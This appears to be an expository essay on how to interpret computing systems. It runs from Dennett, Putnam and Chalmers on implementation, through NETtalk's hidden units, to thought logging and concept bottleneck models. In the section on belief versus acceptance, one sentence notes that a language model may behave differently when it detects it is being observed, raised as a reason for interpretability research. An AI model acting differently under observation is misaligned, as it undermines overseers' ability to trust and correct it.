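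The scientists saw the regularity before they interpreted anything, since they needed only to identify the buttons, the lights and the strings. From the interpretation, they learn what the alpha strings have in common. They can also use it to make new predictions, because someone who has learned the code can write a new true sentence, send it down the wire and expect a red light.

Another label that fits is "present in both stores, or derivable from them." Unlike "true," it covers the case where both builders had made the same mistake about the world, so that alpha could send a false sentence and the light would still be red.

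### When two interpretations are both good

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that a pattern is real, rather than imagined by an observer, if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list. He illustrated this with rows of black and white squares made of dots, with some of the dots changed at random.

By Shannon's measure of information, a complete list of the dots in a 900-dot picture takes 900 bits. If the squares get a tenth of the dots wrong, a list of the exceptions takes about 422 bits, plus a little for describing the squares. If they get a quarter wrong, the list takes about 730 bits. If they get half wrong, it takes all 900, so describing the squares saves nothing.

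Ascriptions of belief also leave exceptions, because people are not perfectly rational. Suppose two interpreters ascribe different beliefs and goals to the same woman and use them to predict a hundred of her yes-or-no choices. They agree on eighty and are right every time. They disagree on the other twenty, and each is right on ten of them. Both have found a real pattern and are right 90 per cent of the time, but each dismisses as noise ten choices that the other predicts correctly. If this continues, observing more choices will not show that either interpreter is more accurate. Dennett held that in such a case there may be no deeper fact that settles which beliefs the woman really has.

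Realists about meaning, such as Jerry Fodor and John Searle, reject this. They hold that a person's mental states mean one thing or another, whether or not an interpreter can find out which. They can point out that behaviour does not settle what is happening inside, as Dietrich's two multipliers showed. On their view, the tie between the interpreters shows only that a hundred choices are poor evidence about the woman's mind.

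Dennett accepted that behaviour doesn't determine a system's internal design, but he argued in *Intentional Systems* that neural data can't settle a dispute about what someone believes either, because investigators who assign a content to a piece of neural structure have already assumed that the whole system is rational enough to have beliefs. Dennett and Haugeland describe a related position, which they call the most promising approach, on which mental representations have no more built-in meaning than sentences or maps. Dennett thought that, in this respect, people are only more sophisticated versions of the vending machine that takes quarters and quarter-balboas.

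This reply works well against anyone who expects to read meanings directly from neurons, but it is less convincing against someone who treats internal states as further evidence. If investigators found a mechanism that was active in all the choices one interpreter attributes to a single goal, and found nothing comparable for the other interpreter, that would be a reason to prefer the first account, at least as an explanation. Dennett's view that some program states suit their labels better than others leaves room for such evidence.

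### What has to be identifiable in advance

Before ascribing beliefs to a system, Dennett's observer must be able to say what the system is, what information it can receive, what counts as an action by it, and what it needs or is trying to achieve. The observer must also assume that the system is mostly rational, but does not have to identify any of its internal states. The ascription is fixed in advance in that it precedes any examination of those states, but the observer makes it after watching the system's behaviour and can revise it.

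Haugeland's interpreter assigns meanings to individual marks, so deciphering a code commits the interpreter to a meaning for every new string of the same marks. Dennett's observer ascribes beliefs and goals to the whole system, with no rule for matching each belief to an internal state, and is therefore committed only to predictions about what the system will do.

### Logging the beliefs of a language model

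Researchers can record every activation in a language model, which neither philosopher could do with a brain. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using this access to identify a model's beliefs and goals. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a model that represents an instruction not to kill humans. Finding a whole proposition is not enough either, since a model that represents a war may believe one has started or may have the war as a goal.

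He sets the challenge of building a "thought logging" system, which takes in the computational facts about a model, and any relevant facts about its environment, and lists the model's attitudes over time. In his example, the log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

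The opponent in Dennett's example could have guessed much the same entries without opening the machine. Chalmers wants internal mechanisms to support such entries. He places Dennett in a broadly behaviourist tradition that has lost ground to approaches using all the physical facts about a subject. This description fits how Dennett ascribes beliefs, but not how he wants to explain them, since he urged theorists to move from the intentional stance to the design stance whenever possible.

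A thought log needs a rule for getting from activations to attitudes. Chalmers finds two criteria in most philosophical theories of mental content, information and use. A state meets the information criterion for representing cats if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, and the use criterion if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Probes rely mainly on information, while interventions rely mainly on use. Chalmers doubts that either criterion is enough alone and thinks a complete theory is a long way off.

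The methods he reviews also have gaps. Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Probes work only where a researcher knows when each proposition is true, and they don't obviously extend to goals. The features that sparse autoencoders find look more like concepts than beliefs.

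A complete log may also be impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably believes endless others that follow from it, the problem Dennett raised with 100 and 102. Chalmers suggests logging only the currently active attitudes. He also says that belief and desire plausibly consist partly in acting in ways one believes will bring about what one desires. His programme therefore keeps part of Dennett's rationality constraint, even though it starts from internal states.

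Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such programmes start in the wrong place. They say researchers commonly list the properties of a belief and then look for an internal representation that has them. On one list, a belief should be accurate, fit with other beliefs, occur across different subjects and help to produce the output. But a representation could have these properties without being a belief. For example, a lawyer preparing a defence may accept that a client is innocent and consistently act on it while privately doubting it.

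On this view, belief responds to evidence and stays much the same from one context to another, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes. An investigator could therefore keep the evidence fixed, raise the stakes, and see whether the system still treats the claim as true. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to detect this difference. They add that "true" and "widely believed by experts" may fit a probe's training examples equally well, the same ambiguity as in the two black boxes.

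Friedman and Duede would begin by observing what models do as researchers vary the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation and the model's training or standing instructions. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked language models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and also had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, their answers and choices both shifted. The experiment shows that context changes what models say and do, but it doesn't show whether they believe what they say or merely accept it, because it didn't vary the stakes while holding the evidence fixed. Friedman and Duede themselves say that the result can be stated without mentioning genuine beliefs.

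Friedman and Duede's argument is stronger as a case for setting criteria before interpreting internal states than as a case for studying behaviour alone, and they don't reject work on internal mechanisms. Before researchers can label a representation a belief, they have to decide what would distinguish it from acceptance, because the activations don't determine that distinction. Once they have chosen the contexts, they can record activations along with behaviour and see whether a probe's reading changes with the stakes. Behaviour can also mislead, as Friedman and Duede acknowledge, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. Researchers who suspect this have a reason to examine its internal states too.

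## A wall that runs a word processor: what happens when nothing is fixed first

Haugeland's finder could tell the printed marks apart before looking for their meanings, and Dennett's observer knew what counted as a move. Suppose an interpreter starts with neither kind of knowledge and may treat any physical state as any symbol. Searle concluded in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him would then be running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs.

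Searle did not show how to find the pattern, but Hilary Putnam had already given a method in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system (one exposed to outside influences) realises every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers reconstructs the argument and replies to it. On his reconstruction, a system implements an automaton if someone can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that the physical changes follow the automaton's rule, with each physical state causing the next.

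### Fitting a rock to a traffic light

A traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red is a three-state automaton. An interpreter can map a rock's states onto the automaton's states in four steps.

1. Observe the rock at six moments, a minute apart, and call its complete physical states r1 to r6.
2. Start the traffic light's rule at red and write out its first six states.
3. Put the two lists side by side and pair the entries.
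4. Define "red" as r1 or r4, "green" as r2 or r5, and "amber" as r3 or r6.

| Time | State of the rock | Working traffic light | Light that sticks on amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r1 | red | red |
| 12:01 | r2 | green | green |
| 12:02 | r3 | amber | amber |
| 12:03 | r4 | red | amber |
| 12:04 | r5 | green | amber |
| 12:05 | r6 | amber | amber |

Under these definitions, the rock went through the traffic light's cycle twice. It also behaved like a faulty light that sticks on amber, if "amber" means r3, r4, r5 or r6. Any of the three states can follow each one, so there are 27 possible rules, and the same method produces a matching history for all of them.

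The method works only if the six physical states are different. If a rock were in exactly the same state at 12:00 and 12:01, that state would have to count as both red and green. Putnam argued that no ordinary object is ever in the same complete state twice, because electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks keep reaching it. Chalmers accepted this for the sake of argument. Chrisley (1995), in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation*, objected that Putnam could guarantee that states never repeat only by making the time part of the state.

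Each entry in the mapping covers a single observation, the one the interpreter used to write it. The mapping would count r4 as red whenever it occurred, but r4 never occurs again. The rock's six states rule out none of the 729 ways to assign three colours to six moments, whereas Haugeland's six strings ruled out all but two of 1.3 trillion schemes. At 12:06 the rock enters a new state, r7, which none of the definitions include. The interpreter can't use the rock to predict the next colour, and can only add r7 to "red" afterwards to preserve the match. Chrisley points out that anyone who keeps adjusting an interpretation this way gives up the ability to predict what the system will physically do.

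In *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Petroncini argues that a computer chip is different from a wall. The chip's bits correspond to voltages above or below a threshold in particular places, and that mapping stays the same whichever program the chip later runs. Petroncini considers this a more obvious objection to Putnam than Chalmers's, which concerns events that never happened.

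### States the rock was never in

Whenever a traffic light is red, by rule, green comes next, no matter how the light became red. The rock went from r1 to r2, but a kick at 12:00 might have put it into some other state. Putnam argued that r1 and the rock's surroundings determined what came next. Chalmers replied that this argument also relied on knowing the surroundings throughout the following minute, which rules out by assumption any disturbance that could have broken the sequence.

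The rule also covers states that didn't occur. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing, which it enters only at start-up and which leads to red. The rock's history contains no flashing, so the mapping doesn't identify any physical state as flashing, let alone ensure that red would follow it. Chalmers concluded that Putnam had matched only a *trace*, the series of states an automaton passes through on one run. Chrisley used a similar case, an animation of a computing machine, to show why causes matter. The animation shows every state in the right order, but the picture of one state doesn't produce the next.

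*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a reply to Chalmers, defends the weaker claim that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited period. Chalmers's criticism is compatible with that claim, so he and Bishop disagree about whether a trace is enough. A trace is not enough to show how a machine works. A log of a neural network's activations on a fixed set of inputs is also a trace, and an interpretation that fits the log may fail on a new input or after an intervention.

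Chalmers then showed that his requirement is easy to meet. Suppose someone attaches a clock and a dial to the rock. The clock reliably passes through a series of different states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The interpreter can then use the second dial position for the missing state.

| Dial position | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | green | amber | red |
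| 2 | flashing | red | green | amber |

In both rows, each state leads to the right successor, whether or not anyone ever turns the dial to 2. The only further assumption is that the clock never runs out of new states. By this method, anything that contains a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers thought most physical objects contain something that can serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock.

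The interpreter could write out this table before starting the clock, and all its predictions would come true. Fixing the mapping in advance, as with Petroncini's chip, is therefore not enough to exclude trivial interpretations. Chalmers attributed the problem to the automaton's lack of inputs. Such an automaton can only follow one or a few set paths, each ending in a loop, and a clock already has nearly all of that structure.

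### Adding inputs and outputs

An automaton with inputs can go from the same state to different states, depending on the input. Putnam accepted that an interpreter can't choose the meanings of inputs and outputs as freely as those of internal states. This rules out treating the wall as a word processor, since nobody can type on it and read the result.

His narrower claim was that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that would produce those outputs from those inputs. If so, functionalism, the theory that mental states depend on a system's internal organisation, would reduce to behaviourism, which considers only what the system does.

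Chalmers objected that Putnam had again covered only the inputs the system happened to receive. Adding a record of all past inputs fills this gap too. Take two devices that receive 0s and 1s and always print 0. One has a single internal state, while the other switches between "even" and "odd" whenever it receives a 1, although this never affects what it prints. Attach a paper tape to the simpler device, so that each input leaves a mark. After the inputs 1, 0 and 1, the tape reads 101, which the interpreter counts as "even" because it contains two 1s. If another 1 arrives, the tape reads 1011 and counts as "odd". The mapping is correct for every possible series of inputs, so by Chalmers's definition the simpler device implements the more complicated one.

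In Chalmers's example, a complicated device does a long calculation to test whether a number is prime, then prints 0 whatever the answer. A device that only prints 0 also implements this calculation if it has an input record and a dial. Chalmers called this result counterintuitive but saw no way to avoid it for automata of this type.

The tape's mapping is a short general rule that the interpreter can write down beforehand and that holds for inputs nobody has tried. The mapping is flawed because the counting happens in the interpreter's rule, while the device only keeps a list.

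### Requiring separate parts

Chalmers solved this by describing a system's internal state as a list of values, one for each part, and requiring each part to occupy its own physical region. The automaton's rule then has to hold for every combination of values. For the staircase network, h1 and h2 need separate regions, and the lamp has to stay off when h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. No ordinary input produces that combination, but an intervention can.

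Giving each part its own record of the inputs is no longer enough to make the tape trick work, because a part's next value usually depends on the current values of other parts, which its tape doesn't show. Each tape would have to copy all the others at every step. With three parts, the tapes would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length. No practical system could do this, so Chalmers thought it almost certain that Searle's wall does not implement WordStar, even if its molecules once moved in a matching pattern.

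He admitted that the definition still has two faults. It includes these impossibly large systems in principle. He suggested ruling them out by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he didn't work out how. It also excludes some real computers, such as those with virtual memory, which move the same item of data from place to place.

The second fault is serious for neural networks. If an interpreter treats directions in activation space as units, many of them will share the same neurons, so they won't occupy separate regions. Chalmers allowed that a weaker form of independence might be enough. But some restriction is necessary, because without one his requirement is no stricter than the version the tape satisfied. Researchers have since proved that unrestricted mappings can align any neural network with any algorithm.

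### An adding machine as a bridge

Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, asked what makes something an adding machine. He pictured the answer as London's Tower Bridge. The lower span runs from button presses to the display, and both ends are physical events. The upper span runs from pairs of numbers to their sums. An interpretation, I, connects the spans at each end. If someone enters 3 and 4, the display shows 7, and the interpretation has to turn this into a true sum. The same must hold for every pair of numbers that anyone could enter:

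I(display) = I(first entry) + I(second entry)

As in Haugeland's cipher, the usual meanings of the marks don't matter. If a repairer swaps the labels on an adding machine's 2 and 3 keys, pressing the keys marked 3 and 4 gives 6, so the key marked 3 now represents two. Cummins also imagined archaeologists who dig up an adding machine and don't know how to use it. They can work out its interpretation by experimenting, so its meanings need not be settled in advance, but they have to find out which events are inputs and which are outputs.

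If each numeral must mean the same thing on the keys and on the display, choosing what 1 means determines what every other numeral means. Entering 1 and 1 displays 2, so 2 must mean twice whatever 1 means, 3 must mean three times as much as 1, and so on. The machine could be adding single eggs or dozens of eggs, depending on what 1 means.

This holds only if the interpretation must give each numeral a constant meaning. Without that restriction, the machine could also count as multiplying. It displays 4 when someone enters 2 and 2, and also when someone enters 1 and 3. For these to be products, the 4 would have to mean four in the first case and three in the second. The interpreter would have to ignore the display and do the multiplication. Cummins called this cheating. He wanted interpretations to be "direct", with the system doing the computation, and this requirement would also exclude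 the tape that supposedly tracks odd and even.

Cummins admitted that he couldn't define directness. An interpreter can hide a calculation by doing it beforehand and storing the answers in a table. But a machine that adds in base 3 is a real adding machine, even if its user finds converting the numbers as hard as adding them.

A constant meaning isn't always a sensible one. Cummins considered reading the numeral 5 as Richard Nixon and changing the rules of addition to match, so that two plus three equals Nixon. Under this reading, the outputs still match the altered function for every pair of inputs. He rejected it because someone had invented the function to suit the interpretation, but he had no general test for such cases.

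Cummins, like Dietrich, would interpret the machine's internal states step by step. This rules out many meanings for the intermediate states, but other numerical interpretations always remain. He thought these were harmless, because the usual explanation of how the machine adds is still correct even if its states can also represent something else.

### The function and the gloss

Egan builds on Cummins's bridge but distinguishes two kinds of content that a theorist can assign. One of her examples is a theory of how the brain guides a hand towards an object. Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a reference point and 20 in front of it, and a cup is 40 centimetres to the right and 60 in front. Subtracting the hand's position from the cup's gives the required movement, 30 centimetres to the right and 40 forward. A sailor who knows where the ship and a buried treasure lie relative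 to the home port can use the same subtraction to set a course.

The numbers and their difference are the mechanism's *mathematical content*. Egan considers this part of the theory itself, because the mechanism would perform the same subtraction wherever it was. The theorist adds the *cognitive content*, which includes hands and cups, to show how the subtraction helps a person pick something up. Egan calls this description a gloss.

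Egan's account of vision shows how much freedom theorists have in choosing the gloss. A mechanism in the eye or brain calculates where brightness changes sharply. On Earth this helps people find the edges of objects, so theorists say that it represents edges. Egan imagines a planet where light behaves differently and an identical mechanism responds to shadows instead. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. In her example, readers on Earth then need an appendix to learn how the theory explains their own eyesight. "Edge" is the better label for them because they want to know how they see, although the mechanism is the same under either label.

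A theorist can still use the gloss to identify mistakes. If the mechanism responds to a shadow in dim light, the theorist can say that it has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. The mechanism has calculated the change in brightness correctly, so this is an error only relative to the task of seeing objects. Two researchers may therefore agree entirely about what a unit computes even if one labels it "edge" and the other labels it "sharp change in brightness".

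Egan's distinction does not by itself answer Putnam. A theorist who says that some neurons subtract positions has already decided which of their states stand for which numbers. Egan accepts that such mappings are easy to find, and she says that theorists prefer mathematical functions they already understand. Her account explains why one mechanism can have several good labels, but it needs restrictions like those of Chalmers or Cummins to establish which function the mechanism computes.

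### What each reply has to fix

Only some of these replies depend on identifying inputs and outputs beforehand.

| Reply | What the interpreter has to identify first | Unobserved cases the rule has to cover | Freedom left for internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, reliable transitions | Neither inputs nor outputs | Every state of the automaton | Almost total, given a clock and a dial |
| Chalmers, with inputs and outputs | Inputs and outputs | Every state with every input | Any states that fit the behaviour, given an input record |
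| Chalmers, separate parts | The parts; inputs and outputs only if the automaton has them | Every combination of the parts' values | A choice among the descriptions that pass |
| Cummins | Inputs, outputs and the function | Every possible entry | Any reading that makes sense of each step |
| Egan, mathematical content | Inputs and outputs | Every input, in any environment | Whatever the restrictions on the mapping allow |
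| Egan, cognitive content | The ability to be explained | None beyond the mathematical theory | A choice of label to suit the explanation |

Searle would not have been satisfied by any of them. He expected that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall but thought the main problem would remain, because a physical state counts as a symbol only for someone who treats it as one. He compared this to a naturally formed, chair-shaped object, which functions as a chair only for people who use it that way.

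Chalmers replied that an observer can choose which automaton to ask about, but can't choose whether the system implements it. Chrisley similarly separated being interpreted, which depends on an observer, from being interpretable in a certain way, which depends on the system as well. This is a good answer to the charge that every interpretation is arbitrary, but it still allows one system to implement several automata at once. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* treats that possibility as a problem for the idea that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind. Chrisley denied that a science of the mind needs a single computational description. An interpreter who agrees can claim that a description is true of a network, but needs a separate argument to claim that it is the only true one.

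## NETtalk: hidden units named after training

Cummins's archaeologists could find out what an adding machine's keys and display meant before asking how it worked inside. Researchers training neural networks in the 1980s also knew what the inputs and outputs meant, because they had chosen those meanings, but they left everything in between to a learning procedure.

One of these networks, NETtalk, converted written English into speech sounds. English spelling follows rules but has many exceptions. For example, the a in "brave" and "gave" is long, but the a in "have" is not. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described how the network learned to handle both the rules and the exceptions, and then tried to work out what its internal units were doing.

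### Fixed codes at both ends

NETtalk takes in seven characters of text at a time and produces the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. When the middle character is the c in "a cat", the correct output is a k sound. The text then moves along by one character.

The input layer has 203 units in seven groups of 29, one group for each position in the window. Each group has a unit for every letter of the alphabet and three more for punctuation and word boundaries. Of the 26 output units, 21 mostly describe how the mouth forms a sound, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The codes for the k in "Ken" and the g in "guess" differ only in the voicing unit, which is on for g.

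The designers gave no meaning to the 80 hidden units between these layers. The network's 18,629 adjustable numbers, called weights, started at small random values. After each word, the learning procedure adjusted the weights to bring the outputs closer to the correct code, which specified a value for every output unit but not for any hidden unit.

After 50 training passes through 1,024 words of a first-grade child's recorded speech, the network got 95 per cent of the sounds right. Without further training, it got 78 per cent right on the next 439 words from the same child, so it had learned more than a list of words. In a separate experiment on the thousand most common English words, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for one with none.

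### Grouping the hidden activations

Sejnowski and Rosenberg first looked at the hidden units one at a time. About a fifth were highly active for any given letter. One responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities and had no obvious label. Many seemed to respond to particular letters, sounds or pairings of the two, so the researchers tested whether such pairings organised the whole layer. They used a network with 80 hidden units that had reached 95 per cent accuracy on the thousand common words.

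1. Record the 80 hidden activations for each letter of each word.
2. Collect all the cases in which a letter has a particular sound, such as c pronounced as k, and average their activations. This gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, one for each letter-to-sound pair.
3. Join the two most similar lists into a group, then keep joining the closest lists or groups until only one group is left.
4. Look at the resulting tree and describe what the members of each branch have in common.

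An invented example with two hidden units shows how the joining works.

| Letter and sound | Average of unit 1 | Average of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a in "brave" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| a in "have" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| c in "cat" | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| c in "city" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If we plot each row as a point, the two a's are 0.14 apart, so they join first. The two c's are 0.22 apart and join next. Sejnowski and Rosenberg measured the distance between two groups by their farthest members, which is 1.13 for the a's and the c's. These groups join last, across by far the largest gap, so the main division is between them.

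In NETtalk's tree, the main division completely separated vowels from consonants. Within the vowels, pairs with the same letter tended to group together, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound.

The researchers repeated the analysis on three networks that started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and no one could match a hidden unit in one network with a unit that had the same function in another. Yet the three trees had the same main branches and differed only in some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the properties that the networks share belong to groups of units rather than to single units or connections.

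Each of the 79 lists had a name before the grouping began, because the training data supplied the letters and sounds. The researchers named the two main branches "vowels" and "consonants" only after seeing the tree. The method always produces a tree, even from random numbers, so the evidence is how closely the branches matched known categories and how similar the results were across networks.

### How much the output code explains

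In *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure objected that NETtalk's designers had themselves supplied the main division, between vowels and consonants. He sorted the output codes by type of sound and found that the codes for vowels and consonants rarely shared features.

His count exaggerates the difference because it counts separately some features that share a unit in NETtalk. For example, one unit stands for "labial" in consonants and for one of the "front" positions in vowels. But the published code still supports his conclusion. Every vowel turns on at least one of the three output units that stand for vowel height, and no consonant does. Verschure lists one exception, a sound in "logic" that he takes to be the c, but its code, high and front, fits the i much better. The stress units also separate vowels from consonants, since vowels carry stress marks and the other letters carry arrows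 pointing towards the stressed syllable.

The output units receive signals only from the hidden layer, so the height units can't turn on for vowels alone unless the hidden activations differ between vowels and consonants. Any network that pronounced most words correctly would meet this condition, whatever its starting weights. Verschure gave this as the reason the three networks agreed.

This explains why the distinction was present, but not why it was the largest one in the tree. A network could mark vowels with a few hidden units and use most of the others for something else. The output code also doesn't explain why the vowels then grouped by letter, since it represents only sounds. The trees therefore show something about how the networks arranged what they had learned, though less than the vowel-consonant split first suggests.

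The analysis also can't show that "vowel" is the right label, because "sound with a height" and "sound that carries a stress mark" describe the same branch, and the training data never separate them. The imagined translation model's data likewise never separated "doctor" from "male".

Jeffrey Elman trained a network to predict the next word in a sentence, and a cluster analysis of its hidden layer revealed grammatical and semantic categories. Finch and Chater then found very similar categories without a network, by grouping words according to which other words tend to appear near them. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) concluded that such clusters mainly describe the training data. They could also describe what the network learned, because it may have learned exactly those statistics, but the clusters alone don't show how much of the structure comes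 from the network.

The clusters also don't show what the network uses. The output units must respond to some difference between vowels and consonants in the hidden layer, but the distances used to build the tree count all 80 hidden units equally, including any that hardly affect the output. Sejnowski and Rosenberg damaged a trained network by adding random amounts to its weights, and changes of up to 0.5 made little difference. This tested the network's general robustness rather than the role of any cluster. Testing a cluster's role would require replacing a vowel's hidden pattern with a consonant's and checking whether the output changed to match. Researchers later tried this kind of intervention on a network trained on Othello moves.

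### Building the system before explaining it

Classical cognitive science, at least officially, works in the opposite order. *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of the book *Representation Reconsidered*, describes the three levels of explanation that the vision researcher David Marr proposed. The theorist states which function the system computes, finds a procedure that would compute it, and then asks which physical parts carry out the procedure. DECtalk, a commercial speech system of the 1980s, was built in much this way. It looked up common and irregular words in a table and applied pronunciation rules to the rest, so its designers knew what each rule was for before the system produced any speech.

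In the classical approach, researchers start with a "competence model", which describes the abstract structure of a solution without specifying every detail of the processing. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* that connectionism, the study of thought through networks like NETtalk, reverses this order, because researchers first get a network to work and then recover from it an account of what it represents. Clark thought that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the closest thing connectionists had to a competence model.

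The reversal was only partial in NETtalk. Before training, the designers had stated the task, chosen the sound features and matched each letter in the training text with its sound. The only part they worked out afterwards was what happened between the letters and the sounds, and they described it using the same categories. The analysis averaged over all the words in which a letter had a given sound, so it couldn't show how the neighbouring letters had determined that sound, even though using context was one of the hidden units' main functions.

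Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a later book by Clark, asked which parts of such a network represent anything, what they represent, and when they begin to do so. The activations change gradually during training, so there may be no definite moment when a pattern starts to represent a vowel. But the distinction between vowels and consonants appeared early in NETtalk's output. At first the network produced the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling.

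Stich also asked when these networks misrepresent something. The labels on NETtalk's clusters don't settle this, because they apply to groups of averages, not to the hidden state for a letter in a particular word. If NETtalk mispronounces a letter, the hidden state may represent the wrong sound, or it may represent the right sound and the output layer may have converted it incorrectly. Telling which happened requires a rule for interpreting single states, such as assigning each one to the nearest cluster, and that rule would need its own test.

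### A network with no separate place for each belief

In an earlier paper, *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, beliefs do not exist. They did not claim that human memory works this way.

According to them, common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause other thoughts and actions. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

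Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by 68 connections. Each judgement involved many connections, each of which affected many other judgements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition had played a part in its answer about another.

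They trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, and no identifiable part held the new fact. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, but the authors saw nothing else in common that would justify grouping them, as common sense groups people who share a belief.

The published input codes suggest a simpler way to get the right answers. Each proposition is a string of sixteen 0s and 1s, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Fur, paws, fleas and legs all have codes with at least four 1s, while scales, fins and gills each have two. A network could check whether the animal is a fish and whether the property's code has at least four 1s, then answer "true" when exactly one of these holds, which is the staircase lamp's rule. This rule fits all sixteen propositions and the one about eggs,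 whose code has three 1s. It also matches the first network's answers to two propositions left out of its training, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false).

If the networks used this rule, they had no separate states for the propositions because they had not stored them as separate facts. They would still have had internal quantities with clear meanings, such as "the animal is a fish". Ramsey and colleagues did not report testing for such a rule. They conceded that a network like theirs might contain a hidden code with a separate state for each proposition, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

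Some critics suggested that a network's belief that dogs have fur is the pattern of hidden activations it produces when given that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years, while an activation pattern lasts only as long as its input. The critics could instead call the belief the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that all such dispositions depend on the same weights, so none can be active while another is idle, unlike Clouseau's two beliefs.

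Other replies accept that a network may have no separate state for each belief but deny that this shows there are no beliefs. Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, expected cognitive science to use kinds of representation very different from those of common sense, but rejected this as an argument against everyday psychology. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, compared the case to physics. Quantum theory does not vindicate our everyday picture of medium-sized objects, but that doesn't mean there are no tables or chairs.

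These replies work well if ascribing a belief describes a whole person, as Dennett held. They are less convincing for Clouseau, because people ask which of his beliefs led him to his conclusion. Asking what he would have concluded without one of them may not settle this, since the other could have been enough by itself. Finding the answer, if there is one, may require evidence about what happened inside him.

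## Models trained with their concepts named beforehand

To build a *concept bottleneck model*, designers list the properties they want the network to use, assign each one to a unit, and then train that unit to indicate whether the property is present. The rest of the network computes its answer from those units alone. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, by contrast, looked for meanings in NETtalk's hidden units only after training.

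Image classifiers trained with concepts named beforehand date back to at least 2009, according to *CHOQOLATE* (2026). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and described a simple way to apply it, by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept.

### A loss on both steps

One of their tasks was to identify the species of a bird. They used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The first part of the network, g, turns a photograph x into concept values, and the second part, f, turns those values into a species. Every training photograph comes with its correct concepts c and its correct species y. Training both parts together means minimising this sum over all the photographs:

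loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ × [L_C(g₁(x), c₁) + L_C(g₂(x), c₂) + …]

L_Y is the penalty for predicting the wrong species, and L_C is the penalty for predicting the wrong concept. λ sets the weight of the concept penalty. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network, and training does not tie its middle units to the concept names.

This invented example shows how a user can correct a classifier with three concepts and two species. The input is a photograph of a red-winged blackbird in the shade.

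| Concept | Correct value | Model's value | Weight for crow | Weight for blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Red patch on wing | 1 | 0.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Thick beak | 0 | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 2.4 for crow and 1.7 for blackbird, so the model answers "crow". A user who can see the red patch changes its value from 0.1 to 1. The crow's score falls to 0.6, the blackbird's rises to 4.4, and the answer changes to "blackbird".

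In the same example, suppose each penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. After the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the species penalty is 1.10 and the three concept penalties total 2.92. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for the birds, which would shrink the concept total to 0.03. With λ that small, correcting the species would reduce the overall penalty far more than detecting the red patch would.

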